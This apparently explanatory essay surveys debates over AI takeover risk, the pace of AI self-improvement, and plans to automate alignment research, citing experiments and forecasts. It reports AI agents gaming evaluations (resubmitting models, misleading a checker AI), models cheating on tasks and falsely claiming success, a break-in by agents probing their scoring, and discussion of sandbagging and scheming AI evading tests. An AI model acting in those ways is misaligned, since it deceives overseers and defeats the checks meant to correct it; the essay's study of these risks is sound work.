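None of these contributions can help if the first AI able to make them is also the first able to take over. Christiano's argument therefore requires useful systems to arrive long enough before catastrophic ones for people to put the useful ones to work. He expects this because he thinks AI will improve itself much as humans improve it now, by doing ordinary research, and will get better at that research gradually, with no single threshold at which it becomes "smart enough to improve itself".

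He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which selects against any system that holds back. By the time one system can design molecular machines, others will already have shown people something slightly less impressive.

Gradual progress would also let people learn from failure. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity must succeed on its first critical try, but disagrees that it can learn nothing beforehand. Researchers can study small versions of alignment failures and find out which methods work. He is more concerned that nothing forces companies to do this research, because they can build valuable products without solving alignment.

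Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, reviewed the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky in December 2023. She traces much of it to how fast and how smoothly each expects AI to progress. Christiano expects each advance to add a little ability and spread through the economy before the next one arrives, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps with little economic effect before them. Kosoy thinks fairly fast progress is plausible, partly because she believes today's AI lacks several key features of human thinking. Adding each one would probably take a qualitative advance, so progress would come in spurts. These missing features are also why she expects powerful AI to arrive later than either man does.

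Her mathematical point is that smooth progress can still become extremely fast. Christiano had earlier favoured a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to the square of the current level:

dx/dt = x².

Here x is the level of AI ability and t is time. Each doubling of x takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the next takes two, then one, then six months, and x reaches infinity after eight years. Real progress would hit physical limits first, but the curve has no jumps before then.

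Kosoy suggests combining two such curves. One represents AI that helps with research in ordinary ways, such as writing better tools. The other represents AI designed to be as good as possible at improving itself, which starts out worse but climbs more steeply. Developers use whichever is ahead. In an example with invented numbers, the ordinary curve would reach infinity in year 20, but the new approach overtakes it in year 10 and is five times as steep at that point. Someone extrapolating the ordinary curve in year 9 would expect eleven more years, but only three would be left, even though AI ability never jumped.

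She also questions the claim that training would expose hidden abilities. Developers may train a system in a field with plenty of data and then use it in one with little. In the second field it could fail on purpose, and there would not be enough training to correct it. This matters for safety research because success is much easier to define precisely for making AI more capable than for making it aligned. AI might therefore speed up capability research, the dangerous kind, before alignment research.

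Kosoy nevertheless shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", which she thinks carries too many assumptions and leads to political arguments. She prefers to speak of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI, which could be one action or a thousand small measures. Somebody must still design an aligned AI capable enough to be used in such a system, which is one of Yudkowsky's demands. This framing seems better because it focuses the disagreement on how strong the defence must be rather than how many parts it has.

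Yudkowsky replied to the review that adjusting passively safe systems and hoping their good behaviour carries over to dangerous levels will not solve the problem. He doesn't think a clever theory will solve it either. He wants humanity to stop, and to make people more intelligent before going further.

### Whether progress is still gradual

METR's "time horizon", a common measure of progress, is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model, new in December 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, the longest METR had recorded by then. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The model therefore seemed to be a large advance or hardly any advance, depending on how reliable it had to be.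 Much stronger models have appeared since, but judgments of progress still depend on the reliability required. An AI that only sometimes succeeds can be very useful to a researcher who checks its work, and to an attacker who can try again, but much less useful to someone who needs a defence to hold every time.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which found in September 2026 that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after examining the company's internal data for eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on its own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused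 the speed-up, and attributed most of it to the use of AI.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader judgement that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is exactly twice as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast, so METR's central estimate is not far from Anthropic's September finding. The more important difference is that METR included newer models, which Anthropic had not released.

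The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be true, but outsiders have to take much of METR's result on trust.

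A doubled pace is not the kind of jump that Yudkowsky describes. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and METR concluded that it cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So far this looks more like Christiano's prediction that AI would take a gradually growing part in research, and it also fits the early part of Kosoy's curves. Some researchers expect smooth progress until AI can do research by itself, followed by a jump within months because AI works so much faster than people. If they are right, years of smooth progress would be little help in predicting what comes next. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

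Even some people who expect AI to change the world slowly make an exception for AI that improves itself. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a July conference speech, defends the view that AI's effects will be gradual "unless and until" there is some break in the trend, and gives self-improvement as an example. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was worried enough to call in September for the industry to slow down.

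Another difficulty for Christiano's case is that the strongest models are not public. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. Public models can use up free energy by taking up jobs and repairing software around the world, while a model kept inside the company can speed up the next model but uses up very little. If the gap between internal and public models grows, progress could be gradual for the developers and abrupt for everyone else.

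METR's result also bears on Christiano's 2022 prediction that by the time AI doubled the pace of research, it would be able to speed up alignment research greatly. AI has now come close to that doubling at one leading company. But METR measured improvements in ability on tasks with clear answers, so its figures can't show whether alignment research has sped up by as much, and Kosoy expected a difference between the two kinds of progress.

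### Christiano's view in 2026

Christiano has become much more worried. By November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within a single year at about a third if developers did not slow down. A few years earlier, in the interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel had summarised Christiano's timelines for very advanced AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano said the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting slower progress.

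Mathematics was one reason for the change. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his argument that AI produced more advances in mathematics during October 2026 than the previous decade had. He asks what would happen if progress in machine learning sped up in the same way. Machine learning is messier, and its experiments need a great deal of computing power, but companies are also putting far more money and effort into automating it. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports his September statement that fully automated research might produce more progress in algorithms within six months than the field had made in almost a decade. According to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*, he forecast that full automation might arrive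 in anywhere from several months to several years.

His estimates of the danger have risen too, although they don't all measure the same thing. In 2019 he guessed that failure to align AI would reduce the future's expected value by about 10%, and called the number made up. In 2022 he put the chance of humanity losing control in this way at around 20%. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he compares the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes precautions will make that chance much lower, but still considers the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policies.

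None of this refutes his claim that smaller contributions add up, but it could leave too little time for them to do so. If ten years of progress happened in one, AI systems might also do safety research faster, but much of the other work would not speed up. People would still need months or years to replace insecure software, move aligned AI into ordinary businesses and persuade governments that the danger is real. Shortening the period of risk doesn't help if the total risk stays the same.

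This helps to explain why Christiano now thinks developers should probably slow down immediately, before they need to stop. He wants them to use the time to improve security, governance and risk management. Slowing down after an extremely powerful model exists would be much harder, he says, because if its developer delayed releasing it, there is a good chance that someone would steal the model or the methods for building it.

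## The case for using AI to make stronger AI safe

Christiano puts safety research first on his list of contributions, and some people place most of their hope in it. They accept that a weak AI cannot stop other developers, but think it could help people learn to build a stronger AI they can trust. The stronger AI would then protect humanity, and it would be safe because of its goals. If this works, weak AI could be the reason humanity survives, even if Yudkowsky is right that there are no pivotal weak acts.

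### The plan step by step

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out a typical version of the plan before criticising it. They work at AISI, the British testing body. The plan has four steps:

1. Developers build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design safety tests. They check that these agents are not scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
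2. The agents and human researchers study how to align the next generation of agents. They combine their results into an estimate of how likely the new agents are to be scheming.
3. If the estimate is low enough, the developers put the new agents to work, partly on research into the generation after them.
4. The agents take over more of the research with each generation. Once they are better than humans at every part of it, people hand them the main responsibility.

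Proponents hope that each generation will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can align it. As with Christiano's succession of AI generations, small risks can add up over many steps. One failure could also compromise all later generations, since a scheming agent could sabotage the research on its successors.

The central milestone in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Carlsmith, is AI that safely does every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith calls this an "alignment MVP", a borrowed term based on the business phrase "minimum viable product". He used to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for humans alone to build an aligned superintelligence, but he now thinks that was the wrong question. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research itself,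 so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building one, and it may be much easier. People who could never have aligned a superintelligence alone might manage it with the MVP's help.

Once people had such an AI, they could still check its work and intervene only when they found a problem. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which humans no longer contribute anything to the safety or quality of the research.

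He expects any AI that could escape human control to be able to do alignment research as well as top experts. If so, somebody will probably have an AI that can do this research before anyone loses control of one. The difficulty is getting it to do the work safely. It might scheme, or people might be unable to tell its good research from its bad. Alignment is also a young field with few examples for an AI to learn from, and companies may not give the work enough time, staff or computing power.

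### Whether there is a sweet spot

The safest version of the plan would use an AI that can solve alignment but cannot yet overpower humanity. Let A be the lowest level of capability at which an AI could solve alignment, and let D again be the lowest level at which a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. Such an AI is possible if A is lower than D, but nobody has measured either level.

Joe Rogero of MIRI and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argued about this in October 2025. Rogero started from Greenblatt's thought experiment about AIs that outdo the top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research that people do on computers. The imagined AIs also form more accurate beliefs than groups of experts do and are aligned well enough for people to rely on them.

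Rogero replied that this is already an extreme level of ability. He thought there was perhaps a 60% chance that it would be enough to take over the world, given how fast AI works and how widely people use it. He was more than 90% confident that an AI able to solve alignment would also be able to question why it should do so. Any set of instructions contains conflicts and ambiguities that an AI has to resolve, and an AI that is good at reconciling competing values will probably also be good at working out its own. An AI doing alignment research would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AI systems really want, so it would very likely notice if its own goals differed from those of its developers.

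Rogero doubts that weaker AI could make meaningful progress on alignment at all. Even if there is a range in which AI is capable enough to help and weak enough to be safe, he thinks it is too narrow for current methods to hit, and that the leading companies would go past it in pursuit of more capable systems.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He does not think AIs too weak to rebel could take over all safety work. If people relied on AIs for everything, he wrote, those AIs would be able to seize power almost by definition. He hopes that AIs only just good enough to replace the top experts will be much easier to align than a vastly superhuman system, and weaker AIs would add a great deal of labour to that easier task. Greenblatt and others also study how to get useful work out of AIs they do not trust.

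Greenblatt also requires less of the AIs than Rogero assumed. They would have to pursue the intended aims reliably while doing safety research, including on open-ended tasks that people cannot easily check, but they would not need to share human values in full. He thinks sufficiently powerful AIs would also have to keep those aims after reflecting on them. He considers AIs at this level reasonably likely not to scheme even without a major advance in alignment, and he thinks further effort could improve the odds substantially. But he does not regard the present course as safe and was not arguing that companies should continue on it.

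Rogero objects that the plan is circular, because people who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals would not need it to solve alignment for them. That does not follow, since aligning an AI slightly better than human experts may be possible even if aligning a far stronger one is not. But Rogero also points out that nobody knows how to give specific goals to any AI, weak or strong. He suspects that anyone who understood AI well enough to align a weak system thoroughly would have most of what they needed to align a superintelligence.

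The main disagreement is over whether partial alignment makes AI any safer. Rogero thinks it adds "basically zero" safety until people have very nearly solved the whole problem, because a sufficiently clever AI with any of the usual kinds of misalignment would see a reason to take over. Greenblatt thinks the kind of misalignment matters, and that avoiding the worst kinds would be enough for the AI to do the next stage of the research.

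Suppose a research agent has learned to want high scores as well as good research. If it cares only about its present task, its work will be less reliable but it has little reason to seize power, whereas power would be useful to it if it cares about every score it will ever receive. Rogero's argument is much more convincing for the second kind of agent, but he has not shown that training will usually produce it. Greenblatt, however, needs a way to tell the two kinds apart, and they might behave the same way until the second had a chance to take over. The break-in at Hugging Face by agents trying to find out about their scoring also suggests that fairly narrow aims can lead to serious misconduct.

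Rogero's doubt about the companies does not depend on any of this. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months. If D were four times as high as A on this measure, AI would pass through the sweet spot in eight months unless developers slowed down, and researchers would have to solve alignment in that time.

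In September 2026, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers of this acceleration and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### Barak's doubt about an "AI scientist"

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, has a different objection. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* considers a plan to build an expert AI researcher first, have it solve alignment, and only then release powerful AI to the world. Barak doubts there will be time to solve alignment before the release. AI is far better at some tasks than others, several companies and countries are developing it, and businesses adopt it at different speeds. He expects no clear moment when AGI arrives. By the time an AI is a superhuman safety researcher, he expects other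 AI systems to be doing work where failures could cause enormous harm.

He also doubts that one brilliant idea would make AI safe. He compares AI safety to computer security, which relies on many imperfect layers of protection that people have to build and maintain. An AI that finds a flaw in a program helps only if there is already a secure way to send everyone the fix. People can also be slow to act on what they know. In 1996, researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method of checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks followed in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020. An automated scientist would also be open to attack, because it would have to browse the web and use other people's data and software.

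Barak still wants AI to help with safety research, and expects it to do a growing share. He would always devote a fixed and sufficiently large part of all computing power to safety research, monitoring and protection, rather than wait for a period in which AI works on safety first.

His objection is strongest against plans that depend on a single breakthrough by a single system. It is weaker against the step-by-step plan, which uses whatever AI is available at each stage. But supporters of that plan still have to explain what happens outside the laboratory during the research, and how the results will reach developers who did not take part. Barak and some of the pessimists also disagree about what is missing. If alignment needs a few insights beyond human ability, millions of hours of competent work may produce none of them. Barak thinks it needs many layers of ordinary protection, in which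 case that work is very useful, though much of it has to go into building and installing those protections.

### Research with a score and research without one

How far AI can help depends on whether anyone can check its work. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research. In the first, the aim is to improve a number, and everyone can see whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher. The second is ordinary science, where people have a good record of answering questions such as whether an experiment was interesting, whether a theory fits the data and what the theory predicts. The third is conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts about the distant future. In this kind, people mostly have to rely on thinking about the arguments, and their record of reaching agreement is much worse.

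Much capability research aims to improve a measurable score. Alignment research often resembles ordinary experimental science, but some of it is conceptual, such as deciding whether an AI's good behaviour in tests is evidence of how it would behave with real power. Carlsmith is hopeful about automating the experimental work. Large numbers of automated experimenters could then develop better ways to check the conceptual work by testing how AI behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones and finding ways to detect scheming.

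The usefulness of AI can change quickly within one research project. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks estimated that better tools for existing AI could speed up the work by three to five times. At the time, most of the work was trying many settings on tiny models and comparing the results. Two months later, the researcher lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved on to real models, so each experiment took more than three hours and the results were harder to judge. The first estimate may have been right for the earlier stage, but safety research eventually has to move beyond tiny models.

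### Why relative speed matters

A large speed-up in safety research may not be enough if capability research speeds up more. Suppose AI does a share p of the work in some field, s times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole field then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. As an illustration, suppose that AI works ten times as fast as people and does 60% of safety work and 90% of capability work. The two speed-ups are

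safety: 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2

capability: 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 5.3.

Suppose also that, without AI's help, developers would take ten years to build a catastrophically dangerous AI and researchers would take twenty to solve alignment. The researchers would be halfway to a solution when the dangerous AI was built. With AI's help, developers build it in 1.9 years. Safety research goes more than twice as fast, but in that time researchers do only about 4.1 years' worth of work, a fifth of what they need instead of half.

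Making the AI faster would not close the gap. Even if it worked infinitely fast, safety research would speed up only 2.5 times, because people would still do 40% of the work, while capability research would speed up ten times. To close the gap, safety researchers would have to give AI a larger share of their work, or developers would have to slow capability research. If capability research stopped for five years, safety researchers could do almost eleven years of work in that time with the same AI. Carlsmith therefore treats restraint by developers as essential to automating alignment research, rather than as an alternative to it.

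According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, AI already produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck.

Other assumptions would favour safety research. Capability research often has to wait for large experiments on scarce chips, and adding AI workers doesn't remove that wait. If AI could therefore do only half of capability work, capability research would become about 1.8 times as fast, a smaller speedup than safety research gets in the example. Testing may also take longer as AI becomes more capable, since developers can only find out whether an AI does a week's work well by letting it try. Nobody has measured how much of either kind of research AI can actually do.

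### Experiments with a score to improve

The most relevant experiment on automated safety research dates from August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents, which were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, ten known failures to reduce in small open models. The failures included deception, flattering agreement with a user's mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

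Four agents first surveyed the existing research on a failure. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it, and another AI checked the code. The method then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests whose questions the agents never saw. For each test, the score was the share of the gap closed between the original model and a perfect result:

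(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

The researchers combined the test results using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every test to score above zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's result on an extra test that the agents had not been targeting. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced almost every failure in longer automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the improvements were far from complete. In follow-up runs on flattering agreement, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

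For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. The AI cost roughly $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

Those figures exaggerate the AI's advantage. The humans submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck helped them. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that humans choose what to measure, let AI search for promising methods, and then refine what it finds.

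They also tried something closer to the full plan, in which one AI aligns a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt, which used only about 2,400 training examples, brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on this same audit, which covered only the ten failures. The researchers warn that the result does not extend to alignment as a whole.

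A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but some imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the AI that checked their proposals. None of the methods in the final results came from cheating. The researchers note that these agents were not trying very hard to escape detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

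Anthropic reported another success in April 2026, in research on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A group of AI agents closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

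### Experiments without one

The same model did much worse when nobody gave it a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had Opus 4.8 try to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when new data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, the AI had six days, a $3,000 budget for running itself, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the results as they would for a leading AI conference.

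The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI had done all the engineering. It surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers found its initial ideas reasonable. But it dropped those ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets, gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and never started over. Both runs spent less than half of the $3,000.

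Automated reviewers also pointed out to the AI many of the faults that the humans later found, and it generally responded by qualifying its claims. This is a problem for the hand-over plan, because learning that a piece of safety research has failed does little to help an agent that can't think of a better approach. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The AI gave up attractive claims when its evidence did not support them, and it caught five cases of its own helper agents misreporting results.

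Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the team's main members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which the team discloses as a possible bias. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar faults, so the results are less likely to be peculiar to one model or set of tools.

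Both experiments used Opus 4.8, so the tasks probably explain more of the contrast than the model does. But the standards also differed, since improving on an untrained model is easier than writing a paper for a leading conference. The results fit Carlsmith's expectation that AI will automate measurable research first. They also show why the success of Chen and colleagues isn't enough to support a plan that ends with AI choosing its own research questions.

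### What the companies measure

AI companies know more about automated research than outsiders do, but they also have a commercial interest in showing progress. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher that would work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Such a system would speed up both the development of stronger AI and the research to make it safe.

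OpenAI reports that its agents do 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An OpenAI chart in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* shows every category of the company's research activity rising since the start of the year, but more activity does not necessarily mean more discoveries.

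Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much as they would without it. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

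Its most impressive result is in speeding up the code that trains a small model, a task with a clear score. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the original code four times as fast.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement, by collecting 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and having AI models suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately picked human mistakes, this does not mean that AI has better judgement than its researchers. The rise is still relevant, because the agents in the two rejected studies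 failed largely through poor judgement.

None of these figures separates safety research from capability research, so they don't give the two shares needed for the relative-speed calculation. To test whether the plan is working, outsiders would need to know how much faster each kind of research is moving and how much of the companies' AI labour goes to each.

### Known failures and unknown ones

An AI that can reduce ten known failures might still miss an eleventh that nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues tried to test for this with extra tests and longer conversations, which showed that the improvements extended beyond the questions the agents had practised on. Methods that the agents developed against only one test did not generalise this way. But the extra tests still measured the failure that the agents knew they were supposed to fix. A harder experiment would be to hide one of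 the ten failures from the agents, let them work on the other nine, and measure whether the tenth got better or worse. It might well get worse, because fixing one failure can worsen another.

The researchers accept that their method can't address a failure that has no test. Some failures may be too rare or too mild in today's models for anyone to have built a test for them, and become dangerous only in stronger models. Others may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. Each experiment on these failures would take much longer than 30 minutes, so alignment could keep improving but more slowly than capability.

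Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could go wrong in this way even if no agent ever schemes. Developers cannot test whether a powerful AI would cause a disaster by giving it the chance to, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much that evidence is worth. People make systematic errors in these judgements. If they train agents by rewarding research that looks right to them, the remaining errors will be the ones people are worst at spotting.

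Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent puts a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. Models already misreport their work when a task is hard. According to the companies' own figures, cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

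A large amount of research can also give false confidence when the studies depend on one another. Suppose people begin by thinking it equally likely that a new AI is scheming and that it is not. Ten studies then produce reassuring results, each of which is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to

1 ÷ (1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%.

If all ten studies rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than a single study. The chance is then 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 33%. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and they could produce hundreds of such studies faster than people could examine them.

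Human science has the same weakness. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance carried light through space, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues worry that such a correction would come too late in alignment, since a wrong estimate could lead developers to release an AI they cannot stop. They consider two remedies: training agents on easier tasks and predicting how the skill will carry over, or breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check. Both have unsolved problems. With the second, somebody still has to judge the parts and decide how far they depend on one another.

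Success in treating known failures is some evidence about how well new ones can be treated. If AI agents can find a useful treatment for each of ten quite different failures within two days, developers can reasonably expect to respond faster when a new one appears. A faster response helps if the failure appears while its effects are still survivable. It helps much less with scheming, because a scheming AI has a reason to pass the tests and wait.

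Chen and colleagues propose a way to study failures before anyone has a test for them. Researchers would train a model on the history of earlier AI systems to predict which new failures the next generation will show, using only what people knew at the time. They could check each forecast when the next generation arrived, though a correct forecast would be marked wrong if the new AI concealed the failure.

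## The case for systems limited by design

Some people hope to choose exactly what an AI can do, so that it is neither too weak to be useful nor so strong that it is dangerous. They then have to explain how it would help against developers who accept no such limits. Arbital calls this open problem "relevant limited AI".

### An oracle that may only output proofs

Yudkowsky's test case is an oracle that can do almost nothing. People give it a mathematical statement, and it tries to write a proof in a formal language. A simple program, the verifier, checks the proof in a sealed computing environment, outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then deletes the proof, so people see only that digit and nothing the AI wrote. The AI runs in a shielded box and does not know the verifier's exact code.

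Showing people only the verifier's 1 or 0 removes most of the ways in which a hostile AI could influence them. An AI that answers in sentences could persuade its readers, and one that only chose between two policies could still choose the one that suited it. But no AI can write a valid proof of a statement that doesn't follow from the axioms, so people can trust a 1 even if the AI is hostile. They learn much less from a 0, because the AI might have withheld a proof. Yudkowsky thinks people could perhaps foresee everything such a system might do, as long as the verifier has no flaw that the AI could exploit.

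He still says that an oracle that only reports which theorems are provable would save nobody. When he described the problem in the mid-2010s, he knew of no plan for rescuing the world that needed only that information to work. He guessed that such an oracle would have put some branches of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's own research only a week or a month ahead, because MIRI spent most of its time working out what to prove. An oracle that also suggested theorems or AI designs would be more useful, but people would then read its ideas and build on them, which would restore a hostile AI's influence.

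Arbital describes three kinds of task that would solve the problem if they also made great progress against the larger danger:

- The right result is so easy to define that the AI is unlikely to meet the definition in some harmful way that nobody intended.
- An AI that doesn't improve itself can do the task with algorithms that people already know.
- The AI has so few options that people can contain it, yet one of those options is a solution that they can trust and could not have found themselves.

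Theorem proving is easy to define and leaves the AI few options, but in the 2010s it lacked a connection to the larger danger.

### AI-written mathematics in 2026

AI systems now have something like the oracle's ability. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Quartz (2026), each problem had been open for at least ten years, and OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the results slightly more cautiously, saying that each resolves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one.

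On 6 October, OpenAI made a much larger release. It had given another unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most striking claims, including a resolution of the free group factor problem, which mathematicians have worked on since the 1940s. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so these figures don't give a success rate.

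The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that nobody outside OpenAI had verified the company's claims when the manuscripts appeared. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that the company revised fourteen others, and that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean.

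Lean does much the same job as Yudkowsky's verifier. If a Lean proof exists, readers can be confident that the conclusion follows, whatever produced the proof, though they still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. But OpenAI's systems lack the oracle's other limits. People read the manuscripts instead of a single digit, and the models can do much besides mathematics. They are evidence that AI can be extremely good at proving theorems, but they provide little evidence about whether a developer can build an AI that does nothing else.

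Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the AI's proofs. The group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models that other scientists cannot use, and insisted that people still need to understand the results. Safety researchers also need to understand the results they use, because a proof that nobody understands can settle a question but may not help anyone decide what to ask next.

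As Yudkowsky would have expected, hundreds of new theorems have not ended the period of risk. But people have since proposed plans that rely partly on proofs, and one of them is a direct attempt to make powerful AI safe.

### Proofs about a model of the world

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI in 2024. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes their summary. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI affects the world, including what people are unsure about. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which people can inspect, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

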